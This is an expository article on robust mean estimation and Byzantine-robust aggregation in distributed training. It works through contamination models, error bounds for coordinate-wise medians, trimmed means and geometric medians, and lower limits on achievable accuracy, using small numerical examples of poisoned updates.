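# Robust averaging in high dimensions: coordinate-wise medians, spectral filtering and billion-parameter updates

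## The task: averaging vectors when some are corrupted

Robust mean estimation is the problem of estimating the average of a set of vectors when an unknown minority of them have been corrupted, possibly deliberately. Statisticians have worked on such problems since the 1960s, but for decades they made little progress on long vectors. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, recount that every estimator fast enough to run tolerated only a negligible fraction of bad vectors in high dimensions, while the classical estimators that tolerated more were NP-hard to compute. In 2016, two groups of theoretical computer scientists found estimators that were fast and tolerated more corruption. From that work, practitioners have mostly adopted spectral filtering, which finds the direction in which the vectors spread out most, removes or down-weights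 those lying far out along it, and repeats.

The problem now also arises in machine learning, where much of training is averaging. In distributed training, a server sends a model's current parameters, a long list of numbers, to n participants. Each participant uses its own data to compute how the parameters should change and sends back an update, a vector of d numbers, one for each parameter. The server averages the n updates, applies the result and starts another round. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad participant can make this average equal any vector.

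A participant who can see the other vectors can set the average to any value. Let d = 2, and suppose two honest participants send (1, 2) and (3, 2), whose average is (2, 2). A third participant wants the overall average to be (100, −50), so it multiplies that target by three and subtracts the two honest vectors, which gives (300, −150) − (4, 4) = (296, −154). The server then averages the three vectors and gets exactly (100, −50). The same method works for any n and d, and for weighted averages unless the bad participant's weight is zero. An attacker who can't see the other vectors can still move the average far away by sending a very large vector, but can't control exactly where it ends up.

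Discarding very long vectors is a sensible first step that would remove (296, −154) from a set containing (1, 2) and (3, 2), but it isn't enough when d is large. Suppose each of a million coordinates has variance 1. A typical uncorrupted vector then lies about 1,000 away from the mean, because a million small deviations add up. Corrupted vectors can also lie 1,000 away, all in the same direction. No length check will catch them, and if they make up a tenth of the total, they shift the average by about 100.

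### What the adversary may do

Any guarantee depends on what the adversary can see and change. Recent theory mostly assumes the strong contamination model, as defined by Diakonikolas and Kane. In this model, an adversary inspects all n randomly drawn honest vectors and replaces up to f = εn of them with arbitrary vectors. The estimator then receives the n vectors without labels showing which are corrupted. The fraction ε must be below one half, because otherwise the corrupted vectors could be mistaken for the honest group.

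Huber's contamination model (1964) is milder than strong contamination. Each vector is drawn independently from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the honest distribution and Q is a noise distribution the adversary chooses. In the version in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), the adversary may know P and the estimator when choosing Q, but has not seen any of the vectors. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that strong contamination also lets the adversary look at the data first and remove honest points as well as add bad ones.

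Deleting honest points can shift the average substantially. Suppose ten honest participants hold the numbers 1 to 10, with average 5.5. An adversary with ε = 0.2 replaces the 9 and the 10 with a second 1 and a second 2. The average drops to 3.9, although every number received is one that an honest participant might have sent. Deletion alone would have lowered it to 4.5.

Another difference is that Huber's model fixes only the expected number of corrupted vectors, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, whereas strong contamination caps the actual number. This hardly matters with thousands of vectors, but with n = 20 and ε = 0.1, the expected number is two and the chance of four or more is about 13%.

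Theorists also study adversaries of intermediate strength. An oblivious adversary chooses in advance which positions to corrupt and with what values. It can coordinate those values, unlike in Huber's model, where they are drawn independently. The weakest adversary, which Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) consider in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, only replaces a random subset of honest vectors with fresh honest ones. This is barely an attack, but it is a useful benchmark.

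Blanchard and colleagues assume that attackers collude and know every other participant's vector. This can be quite realistic for a server. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which participants post their updates to online storage that the others can read, and the organisers had to add a check against copying. In practice, attackers are less likely to be able to choose which honest vectors disappear, since they normally control certain accounts before the round begins. Strong contamination therefore probably overstates the threat a little. This error is safe because a guarantee proved under strong contamination also holds under the milder models.

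In this literature, the corruption model a paper names may not match the attacker it describes. For example, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) names Huber's model in its problem statement but describes a fully adaptive attacker.

### Measuring error and spread

Euclidean error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the target. If the target is (3, 1) and an estimator returns (6, 5), the coordinates are off by 3 and 4, so the Euclidean error is √(9 + 16) = 5. Small errors accumulate across coordinates, so an error of 0.01 in each of a billion coordinates gives a Euclidean error of about 316. This accumulation is the basic problem with estimators that treat each coordinate separately.

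Spread takes more work. Take four honest vectors, (5, 3), (1, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2). Their average is (3, 1), and their deviations from it are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, the extent to which two coordinates move together. Here each coordinate has variance (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 and the off-diagonal entry is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5, so

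Σ = [2.5, 1.5; 1.5, 2.5].

Σ gives the variance along any direction, not only along the axes. These four vectors vary most along the direction (1, 1), where the variance is 4, and least along (1, −1), where it is 1. The largest variance along any direction is the spectral norm, ‖Σ‖ = 4. Checking the coordinates one at a time would give a variance of 2.5 for each and miss the direction of largest variance.

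The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the coordinate variances, here 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. It also equals the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean (8, 8, 2 and 2 average to 5). Even without an attacker, the average of n independent honest vectors has an expected squared error of tr Σ/n. Dividing the trace by the spectral norm gives the effective rank, 5/4 = 1.25, which is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary substantially. It ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one line, to d, when every direction has the same variance. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, stress that the sharpest error rates depend on the effective rank rather than on d. Averaging the updates of a billion-parameter model is therefore closer to a fifty-dimensional problem if the updates vary in only fifty directions.

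No method can guarantee an accurate average unless the spread of the honest values is limited. Suppose a server receives twenty numbers, eighteen zeros and two 90s, and knows that two of the twenty are corrupt. If the 90s are corrupt, the honest average is 0. If two of the zeros are corrupt, the honest numbers are sixteen zeros and two 90s, with an average of 10. The server receives the same data in both cases, so its output will be off by at least 5 in one of them. If the 90s were 90 million instead, that error would be at least 5 million. In the original example, the honest standard deviation would be about 28 if two zeros were corrupt, so if the server knows from other evidence that it is below 10, the honest average must be 0.

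More data doesn't remove the difficulty. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions on the real line, each of which puts probability ε exactly at its mean. Without corruption, the mean is easy to find because it is the only value that repeats. An adversary who moves the repeated samples elsewhere erases all information about the mean, however large n is.

### Two different targets

So far "the mean" has referred to two different things. One is μ, the mean of the distribution that the honest vectors come from, which Oliveira and colleagues estimate, as do most statisticians. The other is the average of the honest vectors the server received, which is (3, 1) in the example above. If μ were (2, 2), an estimator that returned (3, 1) would have no error as an estimate of that average, but an error of √2 ≈ 1.4 as an estimate of μ.

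Work on distributed training tends to measure error against the average of the honest vectors. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones, the squared distance from the rule's output to the honest average is at most κ times the honest vectors' average squared distance from that average. The definition mentions no probability distribution because participants hold different data and their honest updates need not come from a common distribution. These differences in data also mean that an honest participant with unusual data can look just like a corrupt one.

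The choice of target changes how good an estimator looks. Iverson and colleagues illustrate this with the median of n numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1, one of them corrupted. The standard guarantee is that the median is within order 1/√n of μ, but nearly all of that error comes from sampling rather than the attacker. The corruption itself moves the median by order 1/n. For n = 10,000, the two errors are roughly 0.01 and 0.0001.

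The gap takes another form with long vectors. For Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in every direction, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable error against μ is about ε + √(d/n). Among estimators that are accurate on clean data, the best achievable bound on the shift that corruption causes is about ε + √(εd/n). With d = 10,000, n = 100 and a single corrupted vector, the first is about 10 and the second about 1. Someone estimating μ could reasonably ignore the attacker here, since sampling error is ten times larger than the shift. Someone estimating the honest average has no sampling error to mask the shift. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about why the second problem is harder. The √(εd/n) term appears even when the adversary only replaces honest vectors with fresh honest ones.

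Chen and colleagues aim to estimate a slightly different average, that of the original data, including the vectors that the adversary later removed. In the example with the numbers 1 to 10, the original average was 5.5 and the survivors' average was 4.5. For a server, the survivors' average makes more sense, because a fake account never had an honest update to remove.

### Where such vectors come from

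Federated learning, in which many parties such as phones or hospitals train a shared model while keeping control of their own data, is the obvious source of this problem. A service provider coordinates the training. In the original design, each device computes its update locally and uploads it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone-keyboard system that uses 6,500 devices per round, drawn from many millions. In the system's newest version, which has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, devices upload encrypted training data, and server-side code that outsiders can inspect computes the updates. This prevents a dishonest phone from sending an arbitrary vector, though it can still lie about its data.

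Open training runs over the internet are at the other extreme. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, and each round combined updates from at most 20 contributors, 16.9 on average. A validator scored the submissions and selected among them, and the system rescaled the chosen updates relative to their median length before averaging them. Lidin and colleagues did not use a robust mean estimator. Rescaling defeats the (296, −154) trick but does nothing about vectors of ordinary length that are all biased in the same direction, so the run relied on the validator to guard against those.

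The number of participants in a training run can differ from the number of full-length vectors being averaged. *Agora* (2026) trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters with 330 contributor nodes, but each node held only one stage of the model, so no average combined 330 full-length vectors.

The other source is ordinary training in one place. Each training step averages the gradients of many examples, where a gradient is the vector of how the model's error changes as each parameter moves. An attacker who plants bad examples in the training data therefore adds bad vectors to the average. Lee and colleagues cite work that finds it practical to poison 1 to 5% of the examples. Trainers normally never look at individual gradients, but private training requires it. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1 billion parameters on about 518,000 examples per step, shortening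 any overlong gradient before averaging.

| Setting | One vector per | n | d | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard (Daly and colleagues) | device | 6,500 | up to 10 million | up to about 1,500 |
| Open internet run (Lidin and colleagues) | contributor | 16.9 on average | 72 billion | about 4 billion |
| Private training (Sinha and colleagues) | sequence of 1,024 tokens | 517,989 expected | 1 billion | about 1,900 |

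In all three settings d is far larger than n, which is not the situation that most of the theory had in mind.

Anyone replacing the plain average in such a system first has to choose an estimator. A coordinate-wise median takes little computation, but its worst-case error grows with √d. A spectral filter avoids that growth but requires more computation and more assumptions. The filter also needs a stopping rule, because it starts removing honest participants if it runs too long. The original rule compares the largest remaining variance with a threshold based on the honest variance, but Lee and colleagues object that a trainer without clean data cannot know the honest variance.

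The measure of spread is also a choice, and it is easy to overlook. Allouah and colleagues scale their error bound by the trace of the covariance matrix Σ, while Lee and colleagues use its spectral norm. Neither formula needs to contain d, but if the honest vectors vary equally in every direction, the square roots of the two quantities differ by a factor of √d, about 32,000 for a billion parameters. The filter also has to be practical to run. For a billion-parameter update, Σ has 10¹⁸ entries, which take up about four exabytes at four bytes each, so the filter has to find the direction of largest variance without constructing Σ.

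## Working out the error of a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean

The cheapest robust mean estimators replace the average in each coordinate with something that a few extreme values cannot drag away. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define the two standard choices. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.)

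The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values in each coordinate and outputs the middle one, or normally the average of the two middle ones if n is even. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean takes a parameter β, where 0 ≤ β < 1/2. In each coordinate it discards the largest βn and smallest βn values, then averages the remaining (1 − 2β)n. Both estimators only have to sort d short lists, which takes little more time than reading the vectors.

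Suppose the honest vectors are again (5, 3), (1, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2), whose average is (3, 1), and a corrupted vector (100, 100) is added. The sorted first coordinates are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 100, so the median is 4. Trimming one value from each end (β = 0.2) leaves 2, 4 and 5, which average 3.67. The sorted second coordinates are −1, 0, 2, 3 and 100, with a median of 2 and a trimmed mean of 1.67. The coordinate-wise median is (4, 2), at a distance of 1.4 from the honest average, and the trimmed mean is (3.67, 1.67), at a distance of 0.94. The plain average of all five vectors is (22.4, 20.8).

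The median's output, (4, 2), isn't one of the five vectors. Its first coordinate comes from (4, 0) and its second from (2, 2), because the median is calculated separately for each coordinate, regardless of which values belong to the same vector. The trimmed mean is calculated separately for each coordinate too, and this causes most of the problems with both estimators.

The median has no parameter to set, but the trimmed mean needs β to be at least ε, so someone has to guess an upper limit on the corrupted fraction. If a server trims one value from each end and two of its twenty participants are corrupt, both can send enormous positive values and one will survive. Guessing too high is safer, but it discards more data from honest participants.

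### The shift in one coordinate

To find the median's error, suppose the honest values in one coordinate follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and a tenth of the values received are corrupted and lie far above the rest. Half of all values fall below the median, and all of these are honest. Since honest values make up 90% of the total, the median is the point with 0.5/0.9 = 55.6% of the honest values below it, which is 0.14σ above their mean.

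The median moves to the point with a fraction 1/(2(1 − ε)) of the honest values below it. When ε is small, that fraction is about 1/2 + ε/2. The bell curve's height at its centre is about 0.4/σ, so the median shifts by roughly (ε/2)/(0.4/σ) = 1.25εσ. The shift is the same however far above the median the corrupted values lie.

An adversary who also chooses which honest values to replace can move the median further. Replacing the lowest tenth with very large values moves it to the original 60th percentile, which is 0.25σ above the mean. The error is still of order εσ, and Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) prove such a bound by the same kind of counting in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. Sampling adds an error of order σ/√n.

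The trimmed mean needs a different argument, which works for any honest values. Suppose that f of the n values are corrupted and that the estimator discards f values from each end. If k corrupted values remain, at most f − k of the values discarded from the top are corrupted, so at least k are honest, and each of these is at least as large as every remaining value. Replacing the k remaining corrupted values with k of these honest ones gives an average of n − 2f honest values that is no lower than the trimmed mean. Replacing them with honest values discarded from the bottom gives an average that is no higher. The trimmed mean therefore lies between two averages of honest values, each of which leaves out f of the n − f honest values.

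This argument makes no assumption about how the adversary chose the corrupted values. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) remarks that assuming a strong adversary can sometimes simplify proofs, and that seems to be true here.

It remains to ask how far leaving out f honest values can move an average. Suppose the omitted values are a fraction q of the honest ones and lie on average a distance D from the honest mean. They alone contribute at least qD² to the variance, so D is at most σ/√q, and leaving them out shifts the average by about qD, or at most σ√q. Exact accounting gives a limit of

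σ√(f/(n − 2f)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values. For small ε this is about σ√ε. With n = 20 and f = 2, it is 0.35σ.

*Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) proves a bound of the same order for a variant of the trimmed mean, with an added term for sampling error. The bound holds for every one-dimensional distribution with finite variance, and no estimator can improve on its order across that class.

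The √ε rate can occur without any attack. Suppose a coordinate is 10 for one honest participant in ten and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3. A 10% trimmed mean discards all the 10s and outputs 0, an error of σ/3. The median also outputs 0. Something similar would happen with a parameter that a language model uses only for a rare word. Most participants' text wouldn't contain the word, so most updates to that parameter would be zero, and the aggregator would discard the few that carried information.

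Bell curves have few such extreme values. The top fraction ε of a bell curve lies on average about σ√(2 log(1/ε)) above its mean, so leaving it out moves the average by order εσ√(log(1/ε)). Diakonikolas and Kane give this rate for the trimmed mean on such data. With ε = 0.1 and corrupted values far above the rest, the trimmed mean shifts by 0.21σ, somewhat more than the median's 0.14σ.

When only the variance is limited, the median can be far from the honest mean even without an attack. If 51 honest participants send 0 and 49 send 2, the mean is 0.98, the standard deviation σ is about 1 and the median is 0, so the median is off by almost σ. A 10% trimmed mean gives 0.975. In general, the median can be up to σ/√(1 − 2ε) from the honest mean, a limit that doesn't shrink to zero with ε. The √ε rate therefore applies to the trimmed mean, and the median needs honest values that are reasonably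 symmetric around their mean.

### Adding up the coordinates

If the honest standard deviation in coordinate k is σₖ, the trimmed mean's squared error there is at most σₖ² · f/(n − 2f). Adding over coordinates turns the variances into the trace, which gives

squared error ≤ tr Σ · f/(n − 2f).

For small ε, the error is at most about √(ε tr Σ). If every coordinate has variance 1, the trace is d, so the bound is about √(εd).

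For Gaussian vectors, the same sum over coordinates gives an error of about 1.25ε√(tr Σ) for the median when the adversary only adds corrupted vectors. An adversary who also chose which vectors to delete could nearly double the shift in one coordinate. The choice of deletions hardly matters when there are many independent coordinates, because the vectors with the lowest values in one coordinate are mostly typical in the others, so deleting them can't do the most damage to every coordinate at once. The error still builds up across coordinates because the same εn added vectors can do the most damage to all of them.

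A better analysis of the median could not remove the growth of its error with dimension. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) prove in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that, for Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in every direction, some corrupted distribution gives the coordinate-wise median a squared error of order d/n or dε², whichever is larger. The best possible estimator has the same sampling term, d/n, but its corruption term is ε², without the factor of d. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, corruption starts to dominate sampling error at about 100 corrupted vectors for the median and about 1,000 for the best estimator.

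The error grows with the square root of the trace of the covariance matrix, and the trace may be much smaller than d. If a billion-parameter update varies in only 50 coordinates, with variance 1 in each, the other coordinates add no error, because the honest participants all send the same value there and outnumber the attackers. With ε = 0.1, the median's error under the attack described above is 0.14 × √50, or about 1. If the coordinate variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the trace stays below 1.65 and the error below 0.18, however many coordinates there are.

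The 50 directions needn't line up with the parameters either. Lai and colleagues prove that for Gaussian data the median's squared error is at most a constant times ε² tr Σ, and that the constant is the same whichever perpendicular axes we take the medians along. Rotating the axes changes the individual variances but not their sum, tr Σ. The error is therefore small when the effective rank is low and the largest variance is moderate.

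An honest vector's typical distance from the mean is √(tr Σ), so the median's error in the Gaussian example is about 14% of that distance, whether d is a hundred or a billion. If each of a billion coordinates has a variance of one billionth, the trace is 1 and the error is about 0.14. The error grows as √d relative to the spread in a single coordinate or direction. This growth is a defect because other estimators can keep the error close to that smaller spread.

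Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the median keeps the error in every coordinate within order ε, so it works well for users who want to limit the largest error in any one coordinate. But a model's behaviour depends on all its parameters together, and many small errors in a consistent direction can add up to a large change.

### An attack with ordinary-looking vectors

Let the honest vectors be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and let ε = 0.1. Suppose every corrupted vector is at the all-ones point (1, 1, …, 1) and there are enough samples to make sampling error negligible.

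The median shifts by 0.14 in each coordinate because the corrupted values of 1 lie above it, and how far above doesn't matter. The total error is 0.14 × √d, which is 1.4 at d = 100 and about 4,400 at d = 10⁹.

The 10% trimmed mean does only slightly better. In each coordinate, about 14% of the values are honest values above 1, so the top 10% it trims contains no corrupted values. It trims the same amount of honest data from the bottom, so the remaining honest values still average 0. The corrupted values, 10% of the original data, are now one eighth of the 80% that remains, and the shift is 0.125. The error is 1.25 at d = 100 and about 4,000 at d = 10⁹.

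The plain mean shifts by only 0.1 per coordinate, so its error at d = 100 is 1.0. This is the smallest of the three errors because discarding honest values only raises the corrupted share of what is left.

The plain mean is still unsafe. The attacker's point happens to suit it, but an attacker who knows that the server uses a plain mean will send something larger. The table gives the errors at d = 100 when every coordinate of the corrupted vectors takes the value shown.

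| Corrupted value in each coordinate | Plain mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The errors of the median and trimmed mean level off, whereas the plain mean's error can grow without limit. The server could discard long vectors before averaging, which would remove the corrupted vectors in the last two rows, where they are 3 and 1,000 times as long as the honest ones. But Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that this only reduces the plain mean's error to order ε√d. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* likewise groups averaging after a distance check with the coordinate-wise median. The median's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a length threshold.

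Checking vector lengths or individual coordinates will not reveal the all-ones attack. Each corrupted vector has length √d, like a typical honest vector. Each of its coordinates is one standard deviation from the mean, and about 32% of honest values are at least that far out. But its deviations all have the same sign, whereas an honest vector has roughly as many positive deviations as negative ones, and they nearly cancel when added.

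We can measure this along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates increase equally. An honest vector's position along it is the sum of its coordinates divided by √d, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A corrupted vector's position is d/√d = √d. That is 10 standard deviations from the mean at d = 100, and more than 31,000 at d = 10⁹. A spectral filter searches for directions like this one.

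A server could spot this attack by noticing that many vectors are identical, but the attacker can easily disguise the duplicates. Suppose the attacker puts 0.5 in each coordinate and adds independent noise with variance 0.75. The corrupted vectors now all differ, and their typical length is still √d. The median shifts by 0.055 per coordinate, so at d = 10⁹ the error is still about 1,700.

The attackers do need to agree on a direction. If each corrupted vector had a random sign in each coordinate, its length would be the same, but most of the vectors' combined effect on the mean would cancel. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, they would move the plain mean by about 0.03 instead of 1.0. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an estimator doesn't have to find every corrupted vector, only those that shift the mean in a shared direction.

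The error from the all-ones attack depends heavily on the choice of axes. If one of the server's axes lay along the diagonal, each corrupted vector would have √d in that coordinate and 0 in all the others. The median would be off by 0.14 in that coordinate and by nothing elsewhere, so the total error would be 0.14 at any d. Lai and colleagues likewise observe that someone who knew the direction of the shift could project the vectors onto it, take an ordinary median there and get an error of order ε.

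Rotating the axes at random doesn't help. The signs of a corrupted vector's coordinates become random, but all the corrupted vectors share the same signs. In nearly every coordinate they therefore all lie on one side of the median and still push it by 0.14. The total error is about 0.13√d, almost what it was before, so the server has to find the right direction from the data.

### The geometric median

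The coordinate-wise estimators ignore which values arrived in the same vector. An alternative that treats each vector as a whole is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. It doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and fast algorithms can compute it.

One can picture it as a tug of war in which every vector pulls on the estimate with the same force, however far away it is. The estimate settles where the pulls cancel. Suppose the corrupted vectors all lie far off in one direction, and they have moved the estimate a distance t towards themselves. They pull straight along that direction with a combined force of ε. Each honest vector lies about √d away, almost entirely sideways, so only a fraction t/√(t² + d) of its pull is directed back towards the honest mean. The sideways pulls cancel one another. The forces balance when

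(1 − ε) · t/√(t² + d) = ε, which gives t = ε√d/√(1 − 2ε).

For ε = 0.1 this is 0.11√d. In the all-ones example, the geometric median is off by about 1.1 at d = 100 and about 3,500 at d = 10⁹. These errors fall between those of the plain mean and the trimmed mean. Lai and colleagues use this balance of pulls to prove that the error can be of order ε√d. Their honest data don't vary at all in the attacked direction, so anyone looking only along that direction could see which vectors were honest. The geometric median still moves, because the spread in the other directions weakens the honest pull.

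### Error rates for distributed training

Yin and colleagues analyse what these estimators do to a whole training run. Each of n participants holds s examples from a common distribution and sends the average gradient over them, and in every round the server combines these gradients with a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. For a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, they bound the distance between the final parameters and the best ones. Leaving out d and logarithmic factors, the rates are

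median: ε/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s

trimmed mean: ε/√s + 1/√(ns).

Averaging s examples divides the standard deviation of each participant's gradient by √s, so the first term is again ε times the standard deviation. The second is ordinary sampling error over all ns examples. The 1/s term arises because the median is biased on skewed data, and this bias shrinks as s grows because averages of more examples are more symmetric. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the first two terms. The median therefore has the best possible rate in ε, n and s when s is at least about n, and the trimmed mean has it even when s is small.

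The median's error bound assumes that the total variance of a single example's gradient is at most V² and that the skewness of each coordinate is at most S. The trimmed mean's bound assumes that β is at least ε and that each coordinate has tails that fall off at least exponentially, which is a stronger condition. For losses that aren't convex, such as those of neural networks, there is only a weaker guarantee that, at some round, the true gradient is no larger than about the same error.

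The full statements of both bounds depend on the dimension d. The median's bound is proportional to V, where V² is an upper bound on the trace. In Yin and colleagues' example, a linear regression whose inputs are all +1 or −1, V grows as √d. The trimmed mean's bound has an explicit factor of d. Yin and colleagues say that the dependence on d in their bounds may not be the best possible.

The median's theorem also has a condition that rules out large models. It requires

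ε + √(d log(…)/(n(1 − ε))) + 0.47S/√s

to be below one half, where the logarithm depends on n, s and the smoothness of the loss. The middle term alone then forces n to exceed about 4d, so a billion-parameter model would need over four billion participants. The last term is demanding too. Yin and colleagues bound the skewness in their regression example by 480, and with S = 480 each participant would need more than 200,000 examples.

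These requirements probably come more from the proof than from the median itself. The proof has to cover every parameter setting that training might reach, and the number to check grows exponentially with d. Yin and colleagues also analyse a one-round method, in which each participant trains to completion and the server takes a single median. For quadratic losses, the corresponding condition contains log d instead of d, so a few hundred participants could be enough even with a billion parameters.

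Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, restate the results so that the dimension is visible. They drop the conditions on skewness and tails, which they consider hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice, and assume only that the spectral norm of the gradient covariance is at most σ². The trace can then be as large as dσ². Up to the factor σ and logarithms, they give

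median and trimmed mean: √(εd/s + d²/(ns))

lower bound for any method: √(ε/s + d/(ns)).

Each term under the root is d times too large, so the error is √d times too large. The excess in the first term is real. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can all err by at least order σ√(εd) for a single average, and the rare-word example produces an error of that order without an attacker if its coordinates are independent. The excess in the second term looks like another result of making the proof cover all parameter settings, since the median of honest Gaussian vectors has a squared sampling error of order d/n, not d²/n. Zhu and colleagues trace the same d² term in one of their own filtering bounds to that step.

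A factor of √d is large even for a small network. *Towards Bidirectional Protection in Federated Learning* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2020) calculates a 223-fold increase in estimation error for a three-layer network with just over 50,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. That figure is √50,000, so it is the worst case, in which gradients vary equally in every direction, and not a measured loss of accuracy. If the gradients varied in only 50 directions, the same calculation would give about 7.

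## Finding the best accuracy that any method can reach

An error that grows with √d only counts against the median if another method can avoid it. Oliveira and colleagues set out the target for an estimator of μ, the mean of the distribution behind the honest vectors. Up to a constant factor, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error should be at most

√(tr Σ/n) + √(‖Σ‖ log(3/δ)/n) + νₚ ε^(1−1/p),

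where p can be any number from 2 upwards and we choose the one that makes the last term smallest. The dimension d does not appear.

The sampling term, √(tr Σ/n), is the plain average's error when there is no attacker. In model training, where n is much smaller than d, this term can be larger than the rest of the error.

The confidence term, √(‖Σ‖ log(3/δ)/n), grows as we lower δ, the probability that the bound fails. With n = 1,000, ‖Σ‖ = 1 and δ = 0.001, it is about 0.09. A term this small is hard to achieve when the data have heavy tails. If we know only that the variance is finite, the usual guarantee for the plain average multiplies the whole sampling error by 1/√δ, which is about 32 here.

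In the corruption term, νₚ measures how far honest vectors deviate from μ in their worst direction. It is the largest value, over all directions, of the p-th root of the average p-th power of the deviation. Since ν₂ = √‖Σ‖, choosing p = 2 gives √(ε‖Σ‖). A larger p gives a higher power of ε, which is a smaller factor, but it also increases νₚ. For Gaussian vectors with variance 1 and ε = 0.01, the term is 0.10 at p = 2, 0.042 at p = 4 and about 0.031 at p = 10, after which it rises.

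The corruption term doesn't contain n, so more data can't reduce it. If every direction has variance 1, the sampling error falls to √ε when n = d/ε and to ε when n = d/ε². Once the sampling error is smaller than the corruption term, most of the error comes from the attacker's corruption.

### Why some error is unavoidable

To prove a lower limit on the error, it is enough to find two honest distributions with different means that an adversary can make look identical.

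The list of eighteen zeros and two 90s was ambiguous in this way. Some error remains even when the variance is limited. Suppose ε = 0.01 and, in a very long list, 99% of the numbers are 0 and 1% are 10. The honest mean is 0 if attackers sent the 10s and 0.1 if the 10s are honest. In the second case, the honest standard deviation is still just under 1. Any estimate will be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

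In general, the rare value can be as large as 1/√ε without the variance exceeding 1, and it then shifts the mean by √ε. A limit on higher moments only forces the rare value closer in. If the average fourth power is at most 1, the rare value can be at most ε^(−1/4), which shifts the mean by at most ε^(3/4). If the average p-th power is at most 1, the largest shift is ε^(1−1/p), which is the corruption term in the target.

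An adversary can do less damage with Gaussian data, because almost no values lie 10 standard deviations from the mean. If two bell curves with variance 1 have means a small distance m apart and are drawn on the same axes, the area under the upper outline of the pair is about 1 + 0.4m. An adversary can add values to data from either curve until the distribution has the shape of this outline, which makes the two cases identical. This takes a corrupted fraction of about 0.4m, so an adversary who corrupts a fraction ε can make two means 2.5ε apart indistinguishable. Any estimator must then be off by at least 1.25ε in one of the cases. The median's shift in one coordinate was also 1.25ε, so no estimator can do better than the median in one dimension against an adversary who only adds values.

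The same argument works in d dimensions if the two Gaussians differ along a single direction, and the limit is still 1.25ε, with no factor of √d. Diakonikolas and Kane, who give a version of this argument, add that the limit is higher for sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's but whose shape is otherwise unrestricted. Two such distributions can be identical except in their tails, where a small fraction of the data has the most effect on the mean.

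| Known about the honest vectors | Order of the unavoidable error | At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε | 0.01 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.02 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Bounded variance | √ε | 0.1 |

These limits depend on the attacker being free to choose any values. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker attacker, whose corrupted vectors are drawn from Gaussians like the honest one but with the wrong means. This attacker can no longer make the data look exactly as if they came from a different true mean, so enough data can reduce the error to any level. To reach error t, the paper's algorithm needs about d/t² samples plus a number exponential in 1/t², and any method needs the exponential part even in one dimension. The model may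 suit honest mistakes, but an attacker who can send arbitrary numbers has no reason to stay within it.

### The Tukey median

The statistician John Tukey proposed an estimator in the 1970s that comes close to the Gaussian limit in any dimension. A flat boundary through a candidate point divides space into two half-spaces, each of which includes the boundary and contains some fraction of the n vectors. The point's depth is the smallest such fraction across all boundaries through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median.

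Under the all-ones attack with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the coordinate-wise median ends up 1.4 away from the honest mean along the diagonal. The half-space beyond the median in that direction contains the corrupted tenth of the vectors and about 8% of the honest ones, so the median's depth is at most 17%. The honest mean has a depth of at least 45%, because any half-space through it contains half of the honest vectors, which make up 90% of the total. Tukey's rule would therefore reject the coordinate-wise median.

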